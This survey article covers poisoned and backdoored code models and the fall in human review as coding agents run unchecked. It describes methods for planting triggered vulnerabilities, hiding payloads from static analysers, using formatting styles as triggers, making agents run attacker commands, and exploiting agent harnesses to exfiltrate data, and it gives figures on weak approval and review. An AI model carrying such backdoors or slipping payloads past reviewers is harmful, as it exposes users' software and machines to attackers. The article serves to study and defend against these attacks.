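# Poisoned code suggestions when coding agents act without review

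## What is a poisoned code suggestion?

A poisoned code suggestion is code that a language model proposes because an attacker tampered with the model's training data. The code usually works, but it contains a security flaw that the attacker chose in advance and hopes will end up in other people's software. Researchers first demonstrated such attacks in 2020 on code autocomplete tools. Similar models now also power coding agents, which edit files, run commands and save changes to a project, often with little human oversight.

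### How a code model learns, and from whom

A code model is a language model trained on source code that can write or complete programs. Software splits the training text into short pieces, called tokens, and the model learns to predict each token from those before it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to make the tokens that programmers wrote more probable. This training doesn't distinguish good code from bad, so if many programmers use an obsolete setting, the model will tend to suggest it too.

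Large models are trained in stages. Pretraining uses a very large body of text, and post-training turns the resulting model into an assistant or an agent. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

Most of the code in training sets comes from public repositories, the project folders that programmers publish on sites such as GitHub. Anyone can create one. The people who assemble training sets often select repositories by popularity, which an attacker can buy. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) noted in *You Autocomplete Me* that about 600 stars, GitHub's version of a "like", put a Python project among the top 5,000, and that online services sold stars. An attacker can also offer changes to a project that is already popular or post snippets on programming forums, as Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor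 Attacks against Neural Code Models*.

Data poisoning means placing material in a model's training data to change what the model does later. The payload is the output the attacker wants, which for a code model is either vulnerable code or a harmful command. A model that produced its payload everywhere would soon draw attention, so most attacks tie the payload to a trigger, some text or situation that sets it off, and leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. The hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. Researchers score an attack by its attack success rate, the share of triggered trials in which the payload appears or takes effect. Each study defines success for itself, so rates from different papers may not be comparable.

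Researchers also use these terms differently. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) uses "backdoor" only when the prompt must contain an added trigger, and plain "poisoning" when any suitable task produces the payload. Schuster and colleagues call the ordinary task the trigger. Their attacker cannot change what the victim types, so has to pick a situation in which programmers already make a security decision.

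### One line of an encryption routine

Schuster and colleagues attacked a code completer that they had built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained on 2,800 popular Python repositories. One test case was a small Python tool that downloads music from a streaming service and encrypts its requests with AES, a standard cipher. AES works on blocks of fixed size, so the programmer must choose a mode, a rule for handling messages longer than one block. Before the attack, the completer assigned a probability of 92.9% to CBC, the safe choice in this experiment, and 3.8% to ECB, the unsafe one. After the attack, it assigned 100% to ECB.

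ECB encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks of a message become identical blocks of ciphertext. Anyone who intercepts the traffic can see where the content repeats, even without the key.

The attack was narrow because its trigger included the tool's name, which appears in a comment at the top of the tool's files. In four files from other projects, the model's average confidence in ECB fell from 5.6% to 0.0%, so a developer who tested for this flaw there would have found the model safer than before. On ordinary completions, the right answer was among the model's top five suggestions 91.1% of the time, down from 92.6%.

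In this case, the researchers fine-tuned the already trained model on their own files rather than planting files in its training data. This is model poisoning, and it requires access to the model somewhere between its maker and its user. To test data poisoning, they added at least 800 doctored files to the training corpus and trained the completers again. The table gives the results for the version of the attack aimed at all users. Pythia is an older completion model that Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio tools.

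| Completer | Unsafe option | Share of cases where it ranks first, before → after | Average confidence in it, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ECB encryption mode | 0.0% → 100.0% | 7.8% → 88.2% |
| GPT-2 | Outdated version of the SSL protocol | 2.2% → 90.5% | 21.4% → 60.9% |
| GPT-2 | Too few rounds in password-based encryption | 0.6% → 77.4% | 8.0% → 24.5% |
| Pythia | ECB encryption mode | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
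| Pythia | Outdated version of the SSL protocol | 0.0% → 39.5% | 0.0% → 36.9% |

Planted files alone were enough to make GPT-2 suggest the unsafe option first, but one of the two attempts on Pythia failed to do so. Planted files were also poor at targeting specific repositories. When the researchers tried to confine ECB to chosen repositories, it became GPT-2's first suggestion in 49.5% of cases there and in 22.0% of cases in other people's code.

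### Hiding the payload

The doctored files of 2020 each contained the insecure code in plain view. A static analyser, which inspects code without running it, can find such files so they can be removed before training. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) tried this on one vulnerability with an existing detection rule, which caught every poisoned file. They then designed two attacks to avoid this kind of detection.

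The first attack moves the insecure code into comments and docstrings, the explanatory notes inside a program. Analysers usually ignore these, but code models still learn from them. The second attack, TrojanPuzzle itself, leaves out part of the payload. The attacker writes several near-copies of a sample, and in each one a random word replaces the missing word and also appears elsewhere in the text. With enough of these copies, the model learns to copy the word from elsewhere in the text into the payload. If a developer's own code later contains the real word in the right place, the model assembles a complete payload that none of the poisoned files contained.

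This concealment roughly halved the attack's success rate. The researchers fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on data that was 0.2% poison, then generated ten completions per prompt. TrojanPuzzle produced at least one insecure completion on 20.42% of the prompts, compared with 41.25% for the comment attack and 41.88% for the older method. With fifty completions per prompt, TrojanPuzzle's rate rose to 38.54%. These figures count a prompt as a success if any of its completions is insecure, so a programmer who sees a single suggestion would meet the payload less often.

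A later attack, CodeBreaker (2024), again included the whole payload but had a language model rewrite it. Yan and colleagues report that the rewritten code got past several widely used static analysers, detectors built on language models, and human inspection.

### What the studies of 2025 and 2026 added

Schuster's GPT-2 and the models in the TrojanPuzzle study, the larger of which had 2.7 billion parameters, are now outdated. More recent studies have examined how much poisoned data an attacker needs and how natural a trigger can look.

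*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor pretrained models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models saw over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Older papers had expressed the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that large models would be hard to poison, because even 0.1% of a modern pretraining corpus is an enormous amount of text for an outsider to supply. However, the backdoor in the 2025 pretraining runs produced gibberish, which is much cruder than a plausible security flaw, and in a related experiment with a different backdoor, further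 training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, used 20 poisoned samples among 454,451 to implant a backdoor in models that summarised code rather than writing it. The result depended on training details that an attacker cannot control. In one setting, the attack succeeded in over 30% of trials when the model trained on examples one at a time, and in none when it trained on them in larger batches.

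An attacker can also get by with fewer poisoned samples by choosing which ones to poison, as Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) showed in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, their method made a flaw-detecting model give the attacker's answer in 70.7% of trials with one trigger, compared with about 57% for an unpoisoned model. That is a gain of about 14 points, while poisoning randomly selected samples gained 3.9. These three studies make it likely that poisoning takes far fewer files than early researchers supposed. None of the three tested whether a few hundred files could make a current model write a particular vulnerability, so that claim is an extrapolation.

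Triggers have come to look more like ordinary code. Ye and colleagues used harmless rewrites, such as replacing one kind of loop with an equivalent one. Their attacks often succeeded more than 90% of the time, though they poisoned 5% of the training data. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) used a project's formatting conventions as the trigger. Automatic formatters apply these conventions to whole codebases, and 68% of the leading Python repositories that the researchers examined require them, so the victim's own editor supplies the trigger. When the surrounding code followed the chosen style, a 32-billion-parameter code model wrote code that failed to check its input properly in up to 95% of cases. Like the 100% result for ECB, this figure comes from model poisoning. The attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it as a secure one, and the attack works only if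 developers adopt it.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Code models write insecure code without an attacker's help, because public repositories contain a lot of it. Before any poisoning, ECB was among the GPT-2 completer's top five suggestions in every test file of the wider experiment, and the outdated SSL version had an average confidence of 21.4%. The music downloader targeted in the attack also contained a separate cryptographic mistake by its own author, which an anonymous reviewer of the paper spotted. Aghakhani and colleagues cite early studies in which GitHub Copilot, a commercial assistant that appeared in 2021, and OpenAI's Codex model produced potentially dangerous code in ordinary use.

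A planted vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker caused the model to write. A poisoned model, a clean model and a person can all write the same call to ECB, so the line of code alone may not reveal whether the flaw was planted. Planted and accidental flaws differ in their pattern and in who knows about them. Accidental flaws appear wherever the training data was bad, and an intruder has to search for them. An attacker who planted a flaw already knows what to look for and, in a targeted attack, whose software to look in. Telling the two apart with confidence would require running a clean copy of the model on the same prompts, as the researchers did, but users of a commercial model don't have one.

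### From completion to agent

With autocomplete, the editor sends the model the code around the cursor, the model returns a code suggestion, and a person accepts, changes or rejects it. A coding agent instead runs a code model in a loop with tools. The harness is the program around the model that gives it files and results and carries out the actions specified in its output. Anthropic describes its coding agent this way in its documentation: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

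Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request for an action, here to open the test file. The harness opens the file and adds its contents to the model's context, the text available to the model at that moment. Anything an action returns, such as a file, a log or a web page, is called tool output. The model then requests an edit, has the harness run the tests, gets an error message and tries again. It may finally commit the change, which records it in the project's history. A single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's description of its own coding agent.

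The model still produces only text, but the harness turns some of that text into actions, within the permissions the user has set. The payload can therefore be an action itself. For example, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) made an agent run an attacker's command in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*.

The early attacks assumed that a person had to accept a poisoned suggestion before it could do any harm. Schuster and colleagues chose flaws that would enter a program if the programmer accepted the suggestion, and Aghakhani and colleagues assumed a victim who trusts suggestions "with little vetting". As late as 2026, Tran and colleagues also assumed that someone would accept the suggestion, and they had in mind experienced developers who use their tools mainly for completion. Experiments are needed to determine how readily people accept poisoned suggestions.

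## How does the harm change when nobody reads the suggestion?

A poisoned model does damage only at the end of a chain of events. Someone has to give it work that contains the trigger, the model has to produce the payload, every check has to miss it, and the payload has to take effect. A simple formula multiplies these steps together:

expected loss = N × e × (1 − d) × x × L

N is how often the trigger situation arises, and e is how often the model then emits the payload. The chance that someone or something catches the payload in time is d, so 1 − d is the chance that it gets past. An uncaught payload takes effect with probability x and then causes loss L. The formula is only an illustration, but it helps to sort the evidence. The attack success rates in the poisoning papers are estimates of e. Removing the human reader lowers d, and the effect depends on how much the reader was catching.

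### Thirty developers and a poisoned assistant

Oh et al. (2023) tested this in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, beginning with an online survey of 238 people. About nine in ten were students, though most had done paid programming work, and 95% had used an AI coding tool. Half said they often or always trusted completion tools, which work like autocomplete, but only 12% said the same of generation tools, which write a whole snippet from a description in English. Of those who replied to a follow-up email, 91.9% were unfamiliar with poisoning attacks.

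The researchers then ran a lab study with 30 professional developers from three companies. The developers had ten years of programming experience on average, and 12 worked mainly in cybersecurity. Ten got a completion tool, ten got a generation tool and ten got no AI tool. The researchers used the TrojanPuzzle method to poison CodeGen, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters, not the ChatGPT of the paper's title. They built the poisoned model into an extension for a popular code editor and didn't tell the participants about the poisoning.

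Each participant wrote three short Python programs: one to encrypt social security numbers, one to fetch student records from a database, and one to look up the internet address of a domain name. The poisoned model suggested four flaws across these tasks. Two of them allow injection, in which an intruder types instructions where the program expects data. The table shows the share of developers whose finished program had each flaw, with the share who took it from the poisoned suggestion in brackets.

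| Flaw | Completion tool | Generation tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 80% (40%) | 100% (90%) | 44.4% |
| ECB encryption mode | 30% (30%) | 80% (80%) | 11.1% |
| Database query open to injection | 80% (30%) | 90% (90%) | 90% |
| System command open to injection | 50% (30%) | 70% (70%) | 20% |

Generation tools did far worse, although people in the survey said they trusted them less. Across the four flaws, developers with a generation tool kept the planted flaw in 33 of 40 cases, compared with 13 of 40 for those with a completion tool. The shares of cases without the flaw, 18% and 68%, both overstate d. Most developers with the completion tool began by searching the web, and when they pasted in a complete example, the tool made no suggestion. They avoided the payload without needing to spot it, so in the formula their habit lowers N and leaves d unchanged.

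The seven escapes in the generation group also had different causes. One developer wrote a program without opening the tool. Another, who accounts for three of the seven, rejected suggestions because he wasn't sure the tool worked. A developer accepted the suggested code and repaired it in only three cases.

Most of the others skimmed the code for its logic, ran it, and submitted it once the output looked right. That check could not have exposed these flaws, because the insecure programs worked. All but one of the programs in the study passed the researchers' functional tests. Expertise didn't help much either. None of the eight security specialists who had an AI tool ended up with a secure encryption key, and one said he was too rushed to think about secure coding.

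In the database task, nine of the ten developers without a tool made the same mistake, so the attack added little insecure code and mainly changed where the flaw came from.

The groups were small, the tasks were unrelated to the participants' real jobs, and more participants regularly used C or C++ than Python. Oh and colleagues also measured only what the developer let through. In a company, a colleague's review, a security scan or later testing might still catch the flaw. The study also predates coding agents. Its generation tool is closer to an agent, since both work from a description, but participants still had to move each snippet into the program themselves.

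### Newer user studies

Later experiments with newer assistants found much the same. *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025) describes an experiment in which freelance developers worked on a password-storage task, some with a manipulated chat assistant that suggested MD5, an outdated way of scrambling passwords. Of the participants warned about insecure AI suggestions, 32% still accepted a weak implementation, often with confidence in their choice.

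Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Beware EviLLM*, attacked the route between the model and the user without changing the model. In one version they altered the standing instructions in the user's ChatGPT account, and in the other they used a malicious browser extension to change the code. Seven of eight participants missed the inserted vulnerabilities in the first version and 10 of 13 in the second, although they had experience in programming and cybersecurity. Someone reading code from a poisoned model faces the same problem, so the result bears on d.

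The study closest to agents involved no attacker. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) watched 14 professional engineers work with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. None mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two caught security problems that the task description had not pointed out. One noticed that the new code would let any user edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. The engineers had just been interviewed about security, which should have made them more alert than usual.

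But d isn't a fixed property of developers. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, found that an explicit instruction to store passwords securely significantly improved the work of 80 freelancers, and that also telling them to use AI didn't weaken the effect. The AI assistants weren't poisoned, so the study doesn't show whether such an instruction would protect against a backdoor.

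These studies suggest that an individual who reads AI-written code without being prompted to think about security catches a minority of flaws. None of the studies gave developers a poisoned agent to use in their normal work.

### Working the numbers

In an invented example, a trigger situation arises 10,000 times and the poisoned model emits its payload in 5% of them, producing 500 payloads. If checking catches 90% of the payloads, 50 get past, and if it catches 10%, 450 do. If agents also write so much more code that the trigger arises ten times as often, 4,500 get past.

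| N | e | Payloads | d | Payloads that get past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 90% | 50 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 10% | 450 |
| 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 | 10% | 4,500 |

The attacker's success rate is the same in all three rows. The ninetyfold increase comes entirely from the way people use the model.

The first row assumes good checking, which looks optimistic for a lone developer given the lab results. Removing a check that catches 90% of payloads multiplies the number that get past by ten, while removing one that catches 18%, the generous figure for the generation tool, multiplies it by only 1.2. If developers were already accepting most code without checking it, handing the job to an agent changes less than it seems to. The larger increases would come from the volume of code and from losing later checks by colleagues and scanners.

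### Vulnerable code and harmful commands

So far the example treats all payloads alike, but d and x work very differently for the two main kinds.

Vulnerable code does no harm until someone ships the program and an attacker finds a running copy and exploits it. If those three steps had chances of 50%, 20% and 10% (invented again), x would be 1%. Having planted the flaw improves the attacker's odds at the second step, but the owner can still repair it at any point before the third. Vulnerable code also does no harm if it is discarded, and *SWE-chat* (2026), which examined real users' sessions with coding agents, found that only about 60% of the agents' output survived into commits.

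A harmful command takes effect when the harness runs it. Reviewing the finished code or discarding the agent's work afterwards can't undo a deletion or the theft of a password, though someone who finds the command in a log may still be able to limit L, for instance by changing the password. So for a command, d includes only the checks that happen before it runs.

Suppose the developer who receives the suggestions catches 20% of 500 payloads, and later review and scanning catch 87.5% of the rest. Together they catch 90%, leaving the 50 in the table's first row. If the same payloads are commands, the later checks come too late, so 400 run. If the agent never asks for approval, all 500 run unless the harness blocks them. The harm each one causes depends on what the agent can access.

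Repeated attempts also raise the risk from a malicious command more than the risk from vulnerable code, because a command can do harm if it runs once, while vulnerable code matters only if it stays in the final version. An agent may try the same problem many times in one session. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of producing the payload, ten attempts would produce it at least once about 40% of the time.

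People who read code carefully don't necessarily give commands the same attention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. A single value of d would be misleading for them. *Kerkoporta* (2026) built backdoored coding agents and ran them only in sandboxes, environments closed off from other systems. An experiment that only counts insecure lines of code needs that precaution much less.

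### Where the formula misleads

Multiplying averages is safe only if the factors are independent, and these aren't. d probably falls as N rises, because people have less attention to give each line when there are more lines. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked proposed changes to open-source AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes had fallen to 36% of the rate in early 2024, before signs of AI authorship appeared. The rate for other changes also fell, to 46%, so AI authorship can't be the whole explanation. A low comment count is also only a rough sign of inattention.

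Ignoring such a link can cause a large error. Suppose half of all projects check well (d = 90%) and half check badly (d = 10%). The average is 50%, so the formula predicts that 250 of 500 payloads get past the checks. But if the projects that check badly use agents so much that they account for 9,000 of the 10,000 trigger situations, the true number is 410.

Attackers face a trade-off between e and d, since better concealment can lower the success rate, as it did for TrojanPuzzle. Payloads from one backdoor also resemble each other, so a scanner may catch nearly all of them or none, depending on whether it has the right rule. In that case, d = 50% could mean that the attack has an even chance of failing completely, which is a different risk from losing half the payloads every time.

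The last objection is that removing the human reader need not bring d down to zero, since an agent can run tests and security scans on everything it writes and doesn't get tired. The checks have to look for security flaws, because ordinary tests aren't enough. As the lab study showed, a program that encrypts with ECB also decrypts correctly.

The evidence here is mixed. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers write two security-sensitive programs each, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. None of the programs was fully secure, and few of the developers realised it. The researchers later returned to the saved chats and asked Copilot to review the code against best practice. For programs that set up a secure connection, Copilot corrected an outdated or unspecified protocol version in 13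 of 14 cases, but added a missing check of the server's identity in only 42%. In the other task, which involved access to Gmail accounts, it neither fixed nor mentioned several of the flaws.

So a single extra request can raise d a great deal for one flaw and not at all for another. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, tested Copilot's dedicated review feature on code samples with known vulnerabilities and got less encouraging results. It often missed serious vulnerabilities, including database injection, and commented mostly on style and spelling. Both studies tested older versions of a product that changes quickly, so their rates may not hold for current agents. Neither used a poisoned model, so we don't know from them whether a model with a backdoor would flag its own payload.

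## How much agent-written code do people still check?

A person can catch a payload only if someone checks the agent's work. The user can approve each of the agent's actions before it runs. A colleague can read the finished change before it is merged into the main copy of the project. The developers can also inspect the whole program before they release it.

People can find vulnerable code at any of these points, but only the approval of actions can stop a harmful command before it runs. Inspections before release leave few public records, so most available figures cover approvals and merges. All of these checks depend on someone who can read code, and some people who build software with agents can't.

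### What an agent may do without asking

When Anthropic introduced an automatic approval mode in March 2026, Claude Code still asked for approval by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the six modes now available to users.

| Mode | What runs without asking the user |
|---|---|
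| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading and editing files, and common file operations such as copying and moving |
| Plan | Reading files, plus commands that a second model approves; edits wait until the user accepts a plan |
| Auto | Almost everything, but a second model checks many actions first |
| Don't ask | Only tools that the user approved in advance |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with no such check |

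In auto mode, the second model blocks actions that look destructive or go beyond what the user requested. The agent usually looks for another way to do the job, and after three blocks in a row the harness goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's documentation now lists auto mode as the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in a popular code editor, on every plan. A developer who keeps the default settings therefore no longer sees most of the approval prompts.

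OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a sandbox that limits what it can do and an approval policy that determines when it must ask the user. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can by default read files, edit them and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but it needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. The user can turn off the approval prompts and keep the sandbox, or remove both.

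Codex users can also pass approval requests to a separate agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing agent allowed 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Only three of the refusals ended with a question to the user.

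By default, neither product requires a person to review the code itself. Codex edits project files freely. In Claude Code's auto mode, edits inside the project skip even the second model's check because the user can review them later in the project's history, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out. This rule is sensible for ordinary mistakes, which are easy to undo, but it also means that nothing checks for a planted vulnerability until somebody reads the finished change.

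### How often people approve, refuse and interrupt

Many users had stopped approving actions before the defaults changed. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

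Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic attributes this to experienced users having switched to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong. Stepping in can correct a task that is heading in the wrong direction, but a harmful command may finish before the user reacts. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Security does not appear on Anthropic's list of reasons, though the list is rough because Claude sorted the 500,000 interruptions in the sample.

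Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API, which other companies use to build their own agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones, where agents took more steps. Anthropic used Claude to classify these calls too, and showed it each call on its own, so it could have missed a later review.

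By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the bypass mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company recommends that mode only for isolated machines, and the figure doesn't separate out sessions that ran on one. Nearly half of active command-line users had also written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. When prompts appeared, users approved 97% of them.

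Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. OpenAI's reviewing agent, which assesses every request it receives, approves about 99%. The same Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, which is a better hint that they approve commands inattentively, though a user may reject a plan simply because they want a different design.

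Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked with an agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

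This is the most direct evidence that repeated requests dull attention, but Anthropic was arguing for the new default it tested against the old one. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own files. Anthropic doesn't report randomizing the position of the dangerous prompt, and if it didn't, some of the decline could reflect hasty people getting through more prompts. However, the test could also understate how often people would miss a real attack, because its commands were meant to look dangerous and an attacker would try to make them look routine.

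Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but pointed out that the other 11% would still have run.

Of the 500 harmful commands in the earlier example, 432 would run if people caught 13.6% of them, and 475 would run if they caught 5%. If these rates are roughly right, developers who switch off the prompts give up little protection. They would lose much more if they had been reading each command carefully, which Anthropic still recommends for high-stakes changes to live systems.

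### Pull requests on GitHub

The next chance to catch vulnerable code comes with the pull request, a proposal to merge a change into a shared project. Other people can comment on it, ask for corrections, approve it or reject it. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents more than doubled between late 2025 and mid-2026. GitHub keeps a public record of each pull request, so researchers can see how people received the agents' work.

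Many studies of agent-written pull requests use a dataset called AIDev. According to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), it contains 932,791 pull requests created by five coding agents, with 6,618 written by people for comparison. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined the agents' 11,048 closed pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars. Maintainers merged 6,774 of them (61%). Only 1,249 of the 11,048 (11%) had no comment from a human.

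In well-known projects, somebody usually commented on an agent's change, and the projects rejected nearly four in ten agent changes. But a comment is weak evidence of a security check. It may concern a name or a missing test, and it may come from the person who set the agent to work. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) acknowledges that AIDev doesn't separate agents that acted on their own from agents that a person invoked.

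*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports less reassuring results for open-source projects. Most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI tool were closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned little or none of the existing code got these changes approved faster than core developers did, and with less scrutiny. The reverse was true of changes written by people alone, as one would expect when a project doesn't know the contributor. The two studies are compatible, since a formal review is a stricter measure than a comment and popular projects have more people available to comment.

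Merge speed is harder to interpret. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from all five agents merged faster on average than those from humans, but four of the five agents also drew more comments per pull request than humans did. The faster merges may reflect light review, but agents also often handle small, well-defined jobs such as updating documentation, which need less discussion whoever does them.

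*Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) reports that Codex wrote 4,338 of the 8,106 bug fixes in AIDev's set of popular projects, while Claude Code wrote 115. An average over the whole dataset therefore describes Codex far better than Claude Code.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covers 224 organisations that publish AI software and counts a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author gave it a formal review. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI were reviewed, and that rate hardly changed after early 2024. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very productive people account for it.

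The review rate fell below 30% among heavily automated contributors, whom the study calls fleet operators. The same group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use. Some of them had evidently been merging unreviewed work already, and agents increased the amount they merged.

### One company that doubled its output

Large AI developers say models now write most of their code. Google put the share at 75% in April 2026, and Anthropic said Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May. Both figures are self-reported, and neither shows how much of the code went unread, since engineers may closely review code that a model wrote.

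*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures both the writing and the reading of code at one company, a mid-sized firm that sells customer-support software and pays for its developers' AI tools without a spending limit. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of new pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

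| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that humans approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
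| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times the baseline. To estimate how much of that came from the tools, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. Output rose about 12% when a developer first used AI, and the gain grew with further use. The exact size of the gain remains uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

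The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Automated reviewers handled much of the rest, and late in the study the company began approving some changes automatically.

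The percentages understate the growth in unreviewed code, because the total number of pull requests was growing too. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. If 89% of the earlier ones had a human review, 11 went without, compared with 99 of the later 310. That is a ninefold increase, and the typical change was also longer. Reviewers left written comments on more pull requests than before, 65 compared with 39, but this number grew more slowly than the total.

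Reviewers paid less attention to code across the whole company, including what people still wrote themselves, and don't seem to have neglected AI-written changes in particular. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those with the AI label were no less likely to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge.

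This was one enthusiastic company with generous budgets and a public target, and He and colleagues consider its productivity gains closer to an upper bound than an average. A firm that adopts the tools more slowly might not strain its reviewers as much.

### What flat revert rates leave out

The obvious signs of quality hardly changed. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that failed to merge rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because it caused trouble, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project.

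These results are good evidence against a sudden, large increase in broken code. If the agents had often crashed the product or removed features that customers used, someone would have noticed and undone the changes.

A security flaw usually causes no such trouble, so nobody has a reason to revert it. A planted flaw may go unused for months. The revert rate could even fall because developers read less of the code, since they have to notice a problem before undoing it. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects and incidents. The flat revert rate is therefore compatible with any d for planted flaws, from close to zero to high.

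The merge rate is no more informative. Most merges used to reflect a human decision, but at a company that approves some changes automatically, a merge may only mean that the automated reviewer did not flag the change.

Review counts also don't measure how many flaws reviewers found. The closest evidence is still the experiments in which developers worked with manipulated assistants and most missed the inserted flaws. Those developers were reading code for their own task. A colleague reviewing a pull request hasn't worked on the change and may know the project better, but sees only the finished code and has other reviews waiting. Such reviewers could therefore catch more or fewer flaws than the developers in the experiments did.

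Suppose, for illustration, that a review with a written comment catches half of all planted vulnerabilities and a silent approval catches none. About 80 of every 100 planted flaws would get past reviewers at the company's earlier rate of commenting, and about 90 would at the later rate. The decline in commenting therefore adds only about 11% to the number that get through. If the number of flaws also grows in proportion to the number of pull requests, the total that get through is about 3.4 times the earlier figure, with nearly all of the increase due to the larger number of pull requests. This calculation leaves out automated reviews, which covered 84% of pull requests by the end and could change the result a great deal if they detect the flaws.

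## What can a coding agent's commands reach?

A harmful command that nobody stops can do whatever its permissions allow, so the loss it causes (L in the earlier formula) depends mostly on where the agent runs.

An operating system runs every program under a user account and checks that account's permissions whenever the program tries to open a file. When one program starts another, the new program runs under the same account. The harness is an ordinary program that the developer started, so a shell command from the agent runs with the developer's permissions, even if the developer never saw the command. In an automated build, the command gets the permissions of the build job instead.

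A harness can set tighter limits, as Codex does with its default sandbox, but some harnesses have failed to control their agents. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents and found 15 security problems, including file tools that worked outside the project folder. By combining these problems, they ran commands of their choice through five agents and took data from anywhere on the machine through four, all without the user's approval. They didn't name the agents, and the makers may since have fixed the flaws.

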